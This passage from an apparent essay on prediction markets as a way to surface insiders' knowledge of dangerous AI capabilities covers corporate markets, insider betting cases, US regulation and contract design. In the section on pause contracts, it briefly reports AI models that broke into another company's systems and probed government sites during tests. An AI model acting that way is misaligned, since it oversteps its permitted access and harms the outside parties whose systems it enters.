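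This also provides some independent support for the combination that worked at Chapman, in a setting that ought to be harder. It suggests that a company with walled-off teams could let a few people with no inside knowledge of the tests, perhaps from the finance department, trade in every team's market. But those traders would learn a good deal from the prices, which may defeat the purpose of the walls.

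### Markets among employees

Companies started trying such markets in the 1990s. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, an October 2021 review by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, lists more than 25 large organisations that have used them, including Intel, Microsoft, Boeing and Goldman Sachs. In one well-known early case, an internal market at Siemens predicted that the firm would certainly miss the deadline for a software project while its planning tools still showed that it could be met. In another, a Hewlett-Packard market that Chen and Plott (2002) studied forecast printer sales more accurately than the company's internal process. Both markets used real money and had only about 20 to 60 traders, and the firms subsidised them by giving staff a starting portfolio or matching their deposits.

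The Siemens case is the closest to what an organiser at an AI company would hope for. Staff knew something unwelcome that the official process had missed, and they bet money on it. But this was only one project, and a market price that implies near-certain failure will sometimes be right by luck.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, provide broader evidence from Google, Ford and an anonymous basic materials producer (the title of their 2013 draft has Koch Industries in its place). They expected trouble from thin trading, weak incentives and traders with ulterior motives, but at all three firms the markets beat the forecasts of the firm's experts, reducing mean squared error by as much as 25%. Such markets typically cover sales, launch dates and demand for product features, according to Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015).

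The 25% cut in mean squared error is equivalent to a cut of only about 13% in the typical error, because the measure squares each error. If the experts' sales forecasts were usually off by 10%, the market's would be off by 8.7%. The 25% cut was also the largest improvement. A gain of this size is useful to a carmaker that forecasts sales every week, but it would hardly change a decision about a single release.

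Gillen, Plott and Shum (2017) ran a field test at Intel with a mechanism modelled on pari-mutuel betting, the system used at racetracks. In pari-mutuel betting, all stakes go into a pool, which is shared by those who backed the right outcome. Corgnet and colleagues count the Intel test among the successful uses of markets in companies. The mechanism suits a small group because nobody needs to find a partner for a bet. But in the ordinary racetrack version, early bettors reveal what they know before the odds are final, so informed bettors again have a reason to wait.

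Google's market provides the most detail about who trades and what mistakes they make. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that its prices were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's stock was rising. New employees tended to take the optimistic side, and people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike. The traders were not typical of the workforce. Engineers and other quantitative staff took part more, and they also did better.

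Some of these findings are encouraging for a market on dangerous capabilities. The people who run the tests are mostly engineers, so the staff most likely to trade are the ones with the evidence. The correlation between neighbours' trades is harder to judge. Colleagues at adjacent desks may trade alike because they have seen the same test results, in which case they should at least trade early. But they may only have talked each other into the same opinion, and then ten trades from one test team may carry little more information than one.

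Optimism is the bigger worry because it could push estimates of danger up or down. Someone who is proud of a model may overestimate what it can do, including its ability to break into networks, while someone who wants it released on time may underestimate that ability. An organiser therefore can't correct the price by a fixed amount. In slides on the Google market, Cowgill and colleagues also list as problems a reluctance to sell ("short aversion") and the pricing of extreme events. Both could affect a security on a severe danger, because such a danger is an extreme event and traders who think the security is overpriced have to sell it.

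### Why companies stopped

Most companies used their markets only briefly. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when the Caltech collaboration behind it did, and Google's closed after its main advocates left. Yagudin and colleagues wrote their review for Upstart, a lending company that was considering a market, and advised against it except for limited uses. They are much surer that companies failed to adopt markets than of why, but they mainly suspect poor software, the difficulty of writing good questions, and the social disruption that markets cause.

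The software was clumsy and few employees were used to thinking in probabilities. The markets also took up staff time, which the review roughly estimates cost Google $1.5 million in wages, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million. Staff often had little interest in questions that would affect a decision and enjoyed ones that were of little use to managers. Even a good sales forecast may not help a company sell more, and a company might not notice if a market made its decisions 20% better.

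Hanson provides part of the social explanation, arguing that markets are unpopular because they take away people's excuses. A price can show that a manager's confident deadline was never realistic. Betting also creates losers, who may start hoping for a colleague's project to fail.

The forecasters who wrote the review sell forecasts and list their own group among the alternatives, so they had a stake in its conclusions. But they have a point that academics have overstated the case for these markets, since researchers tend to publish the trials that worked and leave the rest unpublished. They add that if the markets were highly useful, staff who changed jobs would have spread the news. However, Google has since started a new internal market. Its first one closed because people left, which is weak evidence of how good its forecasts were.

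Some of these reasons are weaker at an AI company. Its staff are comfortable with probabilities, and if it has promised not to release a dangerous model without safeguards, its release decision depends directly on the answer to the market's question. The social problem is probably worse, because a price of 60 cents on "this model can help make a biological weapon" in the week of a launch would contradict the chief executive, whereas a missed printer forecast embarrasses a sales manager.

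### From printer sales to rare dangers

Severe harms from AI models are rare and may take years to come to light, if they ever do, whereas sales figures and deadlines recur often and most are settled within weeks.

Traders need practice to learn from each other. In one of the successful designs at Chapman, a security paid 525 francs if state Z was true. Z was true in the first period, and each trader had a clue that ruled out one of the other two states. A trader using only that clue would have valued the security at 262.50 francs. Its price averaged 230, so there was no sign that the traders had learned anything from each other. The average rose to 428 the next time Z was true and to 510 by the twelfth period. When the security is about a danger that nobody has seen before, staff will always be trading on it for the first time.

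The organiser also needs practice to learn how far to trust the price. Suppose staff trade the chance of a severe incident at 5% for every release, while the company's planners put it at 1%. A run of 20 releases without an incident has an 82% chance if the planners are right and a 36% chance if the staff are right, so it favours the planners by only 2.3 to 1. Twenty releases could take years, whereas 20 weekly sales forecasts are settled within five months.

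An organiser can give staff some of this practice by having them trade on the scores of routine tests, using the same set of contracts for each new model, until they are used to interpreting each other's trades. Nobody has tested whether skill at pricing test scores carries over to pricing rare harms, and the Google results on extreme events are a reason to doubt it.

The evidence from companies applies most directly to deadlines. An AI company could run a contract on whether a planned test for biological capabilities will finish before the launch date. The contract would settle within weeks and could be repeated with every release, and the staff doing the work would know the answer early, as they did at Siemens. A board could learn from the price that the launch was going to happen before the test was finished, but not whether the model is dangerous.

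## What AI company insiders have revealed on public markets

At least one AI company employee has already used confidential information to bet on prediction markets without any organiser inviting them to, and analysts suspect that many others have too. Most of the suspicious bets were on Polymarket, an exchange where people trade event contracts with cryptocurrency. Anyone can look for odd bets on its ledger, which shows every trade, but the ledger identifies traders only by their wallet addresses, so it is hard to prove who made a bet.

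### Confirmed insiders

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee after investigating their activity on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the person had used confidential company information in connection with outside markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the Wired report. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades, so outsiders can't tell which contract was involved, how much the employee bet or whether the price moved.

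A much better documented case involved only play money. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. On May 20, ten days before publication, someone who knew about the statement opened a market on Manifold, where users can create their own questions. The market would resolve to yes if another well-known letter or statement on AI risk appeared by the end of the month.

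The price started at 50%, and traders who knew of no such letter soon pushed it down to 10%. On May 23, another user saw the letter's text, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two others. All three bought heavily, and the price climbed back to around 50%. A few of the insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheaply without giving themselves away. Some of them also filled the comments with jokes, which persuaded some users that the market was a prank.

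One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. But the day before publication, he put the chance of a statement by the end of May at only 55%, because he thought the insiders were unsure of the date. The price was 59% when the statement went online. A signatory who had stayed up for it then bought until the price reached 92%.

Outsiders could tell from the market about a week early that a statement was probably coming, but the traders who knew the date hid it. These traders gained by holding the price down because uninformed traders kept selling to them at that price. The same agreement to hold the price down would earn much less in a small subsidised market with few uninformed traders. But colleagues at an AI company could easily make such an agreement, and most of the theory assumes that traders act separately.

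### Charged and suspected insiders

In the largest case, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering in May 2026. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon" (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York). The contracts were on Google's 2025 "Year in Search" rankings, which list the people and topics users searched for most.

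According to *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading*, a guide for employers by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the account allegedly traded more than 20 of these contracts between October and December 2025 with almost perfect accuracy, after its owner had looked up the likely results in Google's internal tools. The most profitable bet was only $381, Entrepreneur reports. It backed the singer D4vd to be the most-searched person of the year when Polymarket put the chance near zero, three hours after Spagnuolo had allegedly opened the internal data. Spagnuolo did not enter a plea at the first court appearance, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026), and in September asked the court to dismiss the charges.

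Most of the evidence about OpenAI consists of patterns in trading records. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, has flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI-related events since March 2023, based on factors including account age, trading history and bet size. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded from it again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, traders using 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

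The Information reported a smaller episode that December. Over about a week, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. The company released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000.

The browser bets are the most suspicious, because 13 new accounts are unlikely to have arrived at the same moment by chance. But one person can open 13 wallets, and once a secret has reached business partners or journalists, people who have never worked at OpenAI can bet on it. The owners of the four accounts that won on GPT-5.2 could have read the same public hints. People also pay little attention to new wallets that bet on the wrong date, so new wallets as a group look better informed than they are.

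### What the bets were about

None of these bets concerned a dangerous capability. They were on product launches, a chief executive's job, search rankings and the publication of a statement. Even the Manifold market, which was related to extinction, revealed an upcoming announcement but provided no evidence about how dangerous any model was.

That is partly because people can trade only the contracts on offer. A launch date also suits bettors unusually well because it is soon, easy to check and known in advance to many staff. The result of an internal test for biological weapons has none of these advantages unless the company publishes it.

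A launch contract could still carry some information about safety. If a worrying test result delayed a release, a sudden fall in the price of "new model by June" might be the first public sign of trouble. But a shortage of chips or an ordinary bug would cause the same fall. So even if launch contracts are separable, an organiser concerned with safety can't use them to distinguish a worrying test result from other causes of delay.

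An insider's profit does not show that the public learned anything. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) describes bets that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela by the end of January 2026. The bettor risked $38,533 at an average price of about 7 cents and made roughly $485,000, apparently without moving the price much. By contrast, the price for one candidate for the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from 2% to more than 70% in the hours before the announcement, so anyone watching could have guessed the winner.

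On an exchange, an insider can make money by quietly buying from people willing to sell at the old price. Under a market scoring rule, a trader makes money only by changing the forecast, which ties private profit much more closely to public information. The record of public exchanges may therefore understate how much information a well-designed market could get from the same people.

### Measuring informed trading

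In April 2026, researchers released three methods for finding informed traders on Polymarket. Nechepurenko, who created one of them, compares all three in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026).

Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung tested whether traders were skilled or lucky. They replayed the complete history of each of 1.72 million accounts 10,000 times, keeping the size, price and timing of every bet but choosing at random, event by event, whether the account had bought or sold. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of its replays. About 3% of accounts passed. Some will have passed by luck, but 44% of the accounts that looked skilled on one set of events looked skilled again on another. The comparable figure for mutual fund managers is about 10%.

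This test can't separate secret knowledge from good analysis. It also requires an account to have traded at least ten events, so it misses an employee who knows one thing and bets once. To catch such cases, the same researchers searched for accounts that appeared shortly before an event, bet confidently on it and then stopped trading. They flagged 1,950 such accounts in their April draft. Macey and Enriques report that the June version had 967, which made up about 0.2% of trading volume and 1.3% of profits and appeared in only 6% of markets.

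The researchers' count halved in two months, so it probably depends heavily on the cutoff they chose. Their method has had one striking success. It flagged an account whose profit matches, to the dollar, the figure in a criminal indictment over the Maduro bets. But nobody has established how many of the other flagged accounts belong to innocent people.

Mitts and Ofir scored each pair of a wallet and a market on five features: the bet's size relative to other people's bets, its size relative to the trader's own bets, its profitability, how close to the event it was placed, and how consistently the trader backed one side. They flagged 210,718 pairs, which made $143 million in total. Because the screen selected partly for profit, it was bound to find profitable bets, so the total alone doesn't show insider trading on a huge scale.

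A fairer check compares how often the flagged bets won with how often their prices implied they would. Macey and Enriques report an implied success rate of 74.35% and an actual rate of 75.03%. Nearly all of the flagged group's apparent success came from backing likely outcomes. The bets with the highest scores earned $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the rest earned $52.8 million less. Mitts and Ofir do not treat their results as a measure of how common insider trading is.

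Nechepurenko's own method comes closest to what an organiser wants to know, because it measures how much a price revealed and not who traded. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) defines an Information Leakage Score as

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

The score runs from 0, if the price reflected none of the news beforehand, to 1, if it reflected all of it. The Manifold market's price was 0.59 just before the news, and its final value was 1. Its score depends on the starting price used. The score is 0.18 when measured from the official opening price of 0.50, and 0.54 when measured from the 0.10 to which the price fell soon afterwards.

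The timing of the news causes similar trouble. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) could score only 88 of 12,708 candidate markets, and only 12 of those scores stayed roughly the same when the assumed time of the news shifted slightly. Typical scores were negative. One reason is that the price of "will this happen by June 30?" falls as June passes without the event, so an event on June 29 gives a negative score even if nobody misled the market.

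Nechepurenko also collected 32 markets from publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading. Only one qualified for a score. Fourteen were excluded because terms such as "strike" or "custody" were too vague to fix a date for the event. The method has therefore provided almost no evidence so far about the cases it was designed for.

### The law in December 2026

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, treats event contracts as swaps, a type of derivative, and applies its general rule against fraud, Rule 180.1, to them. Under that rule, trading on private information is illegal only if it breaches a duty of trust or confidence, such as an employee's duty to an employer. An engineer probably breaches that duty by betting on a launch date learned in a company meeting, but an outsider who works out the same date from public clues does not.

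The CFTC set out this position in an advisory in February 2026, after the exchange Kalshi disciplined two traders, a political candidate who bet on their own candidacy and a video editor who bet on the YouTube channel they worked for. In April, prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, with using classified information about the operation that captured Maduro to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. Macey and Enriques call it the first American criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market. Van Dyke is due to stand trial in New York this month, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026). Whether the contracts count as swaps remains an issue for the trial.

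Spagnuolo's lawyers dispute the same point, arguing that if a bet on Google's most-searched person is a swap, so is a charity raffle, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They add that US law doesn't apply to an Italian citizen who was living in Zurich and betting on a platform outside the United States, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google. If the courts accept the first argument, the CFTC's fraud rule may not cover such bets. The argument about commercial value could matter for safety evidence, since a note that a test tool had broken may be worth little to a competitor.

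Two new CFTC rules will change what staff can trade and how anonymously. One requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting starting on January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). The other sets out how the CFTC will decide whether contracts on subjects such as war, terrorism, gaming and crime are against the public interest. The agency approved this second rule on December 4 (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026), and it takes effect 60 days after publication. It could well cover a contract on whether criminals will use AI in a biological attack, but probably not one on a test score.

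Congress has been slower. By August 2026, its members had introduced at least eight bills on insider trading in prediction markets. Two would bar federal officials and their staff from trading on nonpublic information, but neither would affect an engineer at an AI company.

Private rules already go further than the law. In early 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi both barred employees from trading contracts tied to their employers, whether or not they know anything secret. For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (March 2026), Semafor contacted more than 100 companies and other firms and found few with explicit rules. OpenAI was an exception. It had recently updated its policy to ban staff from betting on confidential information. Google had no comment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to ban all bets on subjects connected to the employer and to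 make research staff disclose their accounts.

An employee who hoped to warn the public by moving a price would now risk dismissal, suspension from the exchange and possibly prosecution.

### Should insiders be free to trade?

Hanson answers that these markets are for insider trading. If their purpose is to get information from the people who have it, banning those people defeats it. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to say much the same. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him praising a market that "creates this financial incentive to divulge information".

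Macey and Enriques give this view a legal basis. Stock markets raise money for companies and hold people's savings, so there is good reason to protect them from insiders even if that makes prices less accurate. Prediction markets do neither and are useful only for the prices they produce. Macey and Enriques would therefore let people trade on any lawfully held information and punish only those who breach a duty of confidence.

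However, their own evidence complicates the case for letting insiders trade. Citing Gómez-Cram and colleagues, they attribute most of prediction markets' accuracy to the skilled 3% of accounts, which mainly analyse public information faster or better than others. Banning insiders would therefore make markets on elections and sports only slightly less accurate. The argument for letting insiders trade is stronger for dangerous capabilities, because even a skilled outsider has little to analyse when the test results are secret.

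But Macey and Enriques make exceptions that cover most of what AI company staff might want to trade. They accept that contracts on specific corporate events may deserve the same scrutiny as shares. They also want exchanges to refuse to list contracts that create severe incentives to disclose confidential information. A public contract on the test results of an unreleased model seems a clear example. Their article is a good defence of informed trading in general, but it gives little support for engineers betting on their employer's secrets.

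The Center for AI Safety privately asked the creator of the Manifold market to delete it, because an early leak could have spoiled the statement's launch. The creator sold their shares and hid some of the comments, which attracted more attention. Little harm resulted, but a company that sees its test results leak through market prices is likely to show them to fewer people. The public would get one early warning, but afterwards fewer employees would be able to notice a mistake in a test.

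Insider trading on an exchange can seem unfair because insiders' winnings come from other traders, many of whom don't know who they are betting against. Macey and Enriques reply that one side of a trade nearly always knows more than the other, and that platforms should simply tell customers what kind of market they are entering. That is reasonable for people who gamble for fun, but it doesn't address the tendency of informed traders to drive others away. The complaint mostly disappears in a subsidised market, because the organiser has chosen to pay for the information.

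The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 Polymarket bets on unlikely outcomes and identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets. It warns that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and copy them in real time, foreign armed forces and intelligence agencies can too. This risk is the strongest objection to a public market on dangerous capabilities, and it would have applied to the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026.

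These objections apply most strongly to public markets. If a company invites its own staff to trade, and only its board can see the prices, the secret stays inside the company and nobody outside loses money. Staff who trade on what they know would probably not breach a duty to their employer either, since the employer has agreed to it. A regulator or an outside funder can't give that permission, so either would need the company's consent or a change in the law to run such a market.

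## Writing contracts on dangerous capabilities that can be settled

A company that invites its own staff to trade still has to decide which traders won. The danger contract in the earlier examples pays $1 if the model is dangerous, but often nobody will find out whether it is. A year without incident after release might mean that the model was safe or only that no attacker tried to use it. Someone has to judge which, and the people with the best access to the model usually work for the company. If they are the judges, traders will be betting on the company's verdict. An engineer who was sure that the model was dangerous, but expected the company to call it safe, would expect to make money by selling the contract.

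Exchanges have trouble settling far easier questions. In 2026 Cardi B appeared briefly in the Super Bowl halftime show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi, where people had traded $47.3 million on the question, read its own terms more strictly. A Kalshi employee decides such cases, while Polymarket leaves them to a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit what they staked, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. A voter therefore does best to guess how the majority will vote and do the same.

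### Five substitutes for danger

The organiser needs a proxy, an observable event that is more likely if the model is dangerous. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) propose four tests for such contracts in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*. A contract is verifiable if anyone can check the outcome. "AI caused sales of Cheerios to double" fails this test because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. A contract is stable if someone will keep publishing the relevant figure, measured the same way, until the contract ends. It is robust to gaming if no trader can afford to move the outcome, and it has attention if enough people want to trade it.

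The three economists were thinking of official employment figures, which easily pass the first three tests. No statistics agency publishes a figure for dangerous capabilities, and each of the obvious substitutes fails at least one of the tests.

| Contract pays if | Verifiable? | Stable? | Robust to gaming? | Attention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a set score on an outside test | Yes | Until the test becomes too easy | Partly, since companies can train for the test | Likely |
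| The company declares that a threshold is crossed | Yes | No | No | Likely |
| The company delays a release for safety | The delay, but often not the reason | No | No | Little in June 2026 |
| Somebody reports a serious incident | Partly | Partly | Partly, since people can hide incidents | Unclear |
| A disaster happens | The deaths, but often not AI's role | Yes | Yes | Little |

Contracts based on an outside test score are the easiest to settle. Kalshi's *AISPIKE* contract uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Under its terms, the ratings are checked at 10 a.m. each day, and revisions made after the contract expires don't count. Another Kalshi contract, which ClearMarket reproduces, paid if an AI solved one of the open problems in the FrontierMath collection before July 2026. It excluded a problem that AI had already solved, but did not commit to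 a source for deciding whether a new solution counted.

To settle a contract on dangerous capabilities, the organiser would choose a hacking or biology test run by an outside body. Evaluators who have run similar tests inside the company can predict the result, so the price would reflect their evidence. But it would not reflect evidence about whether the test measures those capabilities well. For example, an engineer who knows that the answers leaked into the training data has no reason to sell, because the leak will raise the outside score too.

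A contract on the company's own declaration draws on different knowledge. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing in the following year that it had developed artificial general intelligence, a system as smart as a person. A similar contract on safety would pay if the company announced that a model had crossed a danger threshold in its own policy. Staff who had seen the draft announcement could price it well. But the price could fall because the model did worse on the tests or because managers had rewritten the threshold, and evidence of danger that managers rejected would lower the price when it should raise it. Fradkin and colleagues rule out anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure.

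Contracts on delays and pauses have the longest record. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. It drew 52 forecasters and resolved to No for all three companies. That result is consistent with no model being dangerous, but also with the companies missing the danger or handling it without a pause. According to the background notes to a Manifold contract on the same subject, all three have released models with heightened safeguards.

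Kalshi's version, *AIPAUSE*, has much broader terms. It pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test (Fortune (2026) covers this and a later pause at Anthropic). On a plain reading, OpenAI's pause meets Kalshi's terms. It probably would not have met those of an earlier Metaculus question, copied in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, because that question required a company to pause all training runs above a certain size.

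OpenAI announced its pause only afterwards, on August 18 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Its staff therefore knew about the pause up to two weeks before the public did, but Kalshi's ban on employees barred them from trading on it. The rules in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* also exclude anyone else with material non-public information. In June the contract was priced at 13 cents on Solflare's page and at 10 cents in ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*, which recorded about $5,000 of trading in total and $4 in the latest day. By comparison, The Information put one week's bets on OpenAI's next model at nearly $10 million.

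A contract that pays on the first pause by any company also provides no information after that pause. OpenAI paused again in September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Separate contracts for each company and month avoid this problem. On October 10, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the price of one such contract.

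The staff best placed to trade a pause contract are those who know what managers intend. An engineer who has found a danger that managers are ignoring should bet against a pause. Other proxies depend on what people outside the company know. Orrery's *The market moved* shows, for example, that a Polymarket contract on whether the US government would remove public access to another Anthropic model traded at 31 cents in July 2026. The people with private knowledge of that decision are government officials.

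Incident contracts track actual harm more closely. One on Manifold for 2026 resolves yes only if an AI system out of human control causes at least $100 million of damage, documented publicly by the end of the year. Its sources include incident databases, court documents and company filings. A security engineer who had watched a model probe the company's network would have useful evidence. But the contract excludes misuse by people, so a model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen would not count, although that is a central example of a dangerous capability. The damage threshold also excludes most warning signs. The models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026 caused no reported damage close to that amount. A lower threshold would include such cases, but the outcome would then depend more on whether a company chose to report them.

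In principle, a contract on a disaster draws on everything staff know about danger, but it misses capabilities that nobody uses. It is also the hardest contract to write and pay out. An organiser would do better to offer several of these contracts together, as the score contract helped the danger contract.

### A conditional contract, part by part

Staff may think a disaster very likely if a company releases a model without safeguards and very unlikely otherwise. A single price would combine these two probabilities. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) gives a template that separates them. The template is meant for AI forecasters with access to company records, but it requires the precision of a traded contract. Its example concerns GPT-7, a future OpenAI model.

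| Part | Abaluck's example | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI offers GPT-7 to outside developers before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Whether partial safeguards count |
| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident | What counts as assistance |
| Severity | At least 1 million deaths | Whose estimate to use |
| Horizon | By June 1, 2029 | Whether later deaths from an earlier release count |
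| Place | Anywhere in the world | Very little |
| Causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially | Almost everything |

The objection about Cheerios applies to the last line. Investigators might spend years working out how the attackers had learned what they knew, and might never agree on how much the model had helped. The organiser could name a panel in advance to decide, or drop the causal clause and accept that the price will also reflect the risk of disasters in which GPT-7 played no part. Either way, the contract needs a settlement date well after the horizon.

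A smaller flaw is that the length of use the contract covers depends on the release date. It would cover 17 months if OpenAI released the model on January 1, 2028, but only 12 if OpenAI released it on May 31. A deadline of "within 12 months of release" would be better.

If the condition fails, the organiser cancels every trade and returns the money. Suppose the contract trades at 2 cents, and an insider thinks a release without safeguards would have a 6% chance of causing disaster. The insider expects to gain 4 cents per contract on average if OpenAI releases the model that way, and gets the 2 cents back if it adds the safeguards. The insider therefore keeps buying until the price reaches 6 cents, however unlikely the condition is, and the price becomes a forecast of the chance of disaster if the condition holds.

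The refund shrinks the reward. If the condition has only a 10% chance of being met, the average gain falls from 4 cents to 0.4 cents, and the trader's money earns nothing in the meantime. The organiser can offset the smaller average gain by raising *b* tenfold.

Conditional prices are also easy to misread. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health measure that works but that governments can adopt only when many people are dying. A market would correctly forecast more deaths with the measure than without it. Similarly, OpenAI might release GPT-7 without safeguards only if its tests had found little to worry about. A low price would then reflect those test results, and a regulator would be wrong to conclude that safeguards make no difference. Abaluck accepts that forecasting each remedy's effect is more useful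 in principle, but argues that the forecast would depend heavily on the details of the remedy.

The same template fits more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster. Abaluck would use these to check whether forecasters with inside information are accurate. One candidate is how much a new model can speed up the training of other models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network about 52 times, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. A contract on the next model's speedup could settle within weeks of the test.

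### When the winnings are worth nothing

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a disaster happens. A trader thinks the disaster has a 10% chance, and that money would be worthless to them in half of those cases, since they might be dead or the currency might have collapsed. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* adds the possibility that somebody seizes the winnings. The trader expects a useful payment in only 5% of all cases, so they will pay only about 5 cents for the contract (more precisely, 5.3 cents, because unspent money would be worthless in the same cases as the winnings). An organiser who read the price as a probability would estimate the risk at about half the trader's figure. If the event is human extinction, the contract is worth nothing to any buyer, however likely they think extinction is.

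Doubling the price to correct for this would work only if the organiser knew how traders expected the disaster to affect them. The price can also be too high: if the trader expected to survive the disaster but lose so much that each dollar became twice as valuable, the contract would serve as insurance, and the same 10% belief would justify paying 18 cents.

Long horizons can distort prices even when money keeps its value. Fradkin and colleagues point out that traders on a long contract need to earn at least the risk-free interest rate. At 4% a year, a dollar in five years is worth 82 cents today, so someone who puts the chance of an event at 10% will pay only 8.2 cents. To sell at 20 cents, the same trader would normally have to deposit the other 80 cents for five years, and selling is worthwhile only if the price is above 26 cents. This trader therefore has no reason to correct a price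 between 8 and 26 cents.

If investors came to expect explosive growth from AI, interest rates might rise far above 4%. At 20%, the trader would do nothing at any price from 4 to 64 cents, so others could learn almost nothing from the price about what the trader believed. The organiser can remove this problem by paying the market rate of interest on deposits.

If a disaster would make money worthless, the trader betting on it can be paid up front. Leaving interest aside, someone who thinks the disaster has a 10% chance of happening by a given date would accept $90 now in exchange for a promise to repay $100 if it hasn't happened by then. They get the money while it is still useful, but the other side has to trust them to repay it.

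### Paying people without learning the answer

Some mechanisms pay people according to how their reports compare with other people's rather than with the outcome, so they can settle within days even if the truth takes decades to emerge.

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 25% of staff will call the model dangerous, and 40% do. "Dangerous" then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while "safe" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. Respondents can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, because people who have seen signs of danger have reason to think that others have seen them too. They therefore expect "dangerous" to be more common than the average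 prediction suggests, and people who have seen reassuring results expect the same of "safe". The method needs many respondents, and it produces a count of opinions rather than a combined forecast.

Peer prediction, introduced by Miller and colleagues in 2005, can work with two people. Suppose a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and two reviewers each run a separate test that is right 80% of the time. If one test gives a worrying result, the other has a 68% chance of giving one too. The organiser therefore treats a report of "worrying" from the first reviewer as a 68% forecast that the second will also report "worrying", and a report of "fine" as a 32% forecast. It pays the first reviewer $100 plus 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability this forecast assigned to the second reviewer's actual report. If the second reviewer is honest, the first can expect $37.31 for reporting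 honestly and $10.18 for lying. But if both always report "worrying" without looking, each earns $61.43. Polymarket's vote has a similar weakness, since it also rewards agreement.

Srinivasan and colleagues build a market that avoids rewarding mere repetition. Their payment rule works like this:

1. Traders take turns, once each, to move a shared forecast.
2. After every turn, the organiser ends the market with a small fixed probability. To score 20 traders on average and leave out the last six, it would use 1/26.
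3. The last six traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is in the position of someone holding ordinary contracts, except that each contract pays the final forecast instead of $1 or nothing.

With *b* at 100, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 80% buys 138.6 contracts for $91.63. If the market ends at 90%, each contract pays 90 cents and the trader gains $33.14. If it ends at 30%, the trader loses $50.04. Traders who repeat the current forecast earn nothing.

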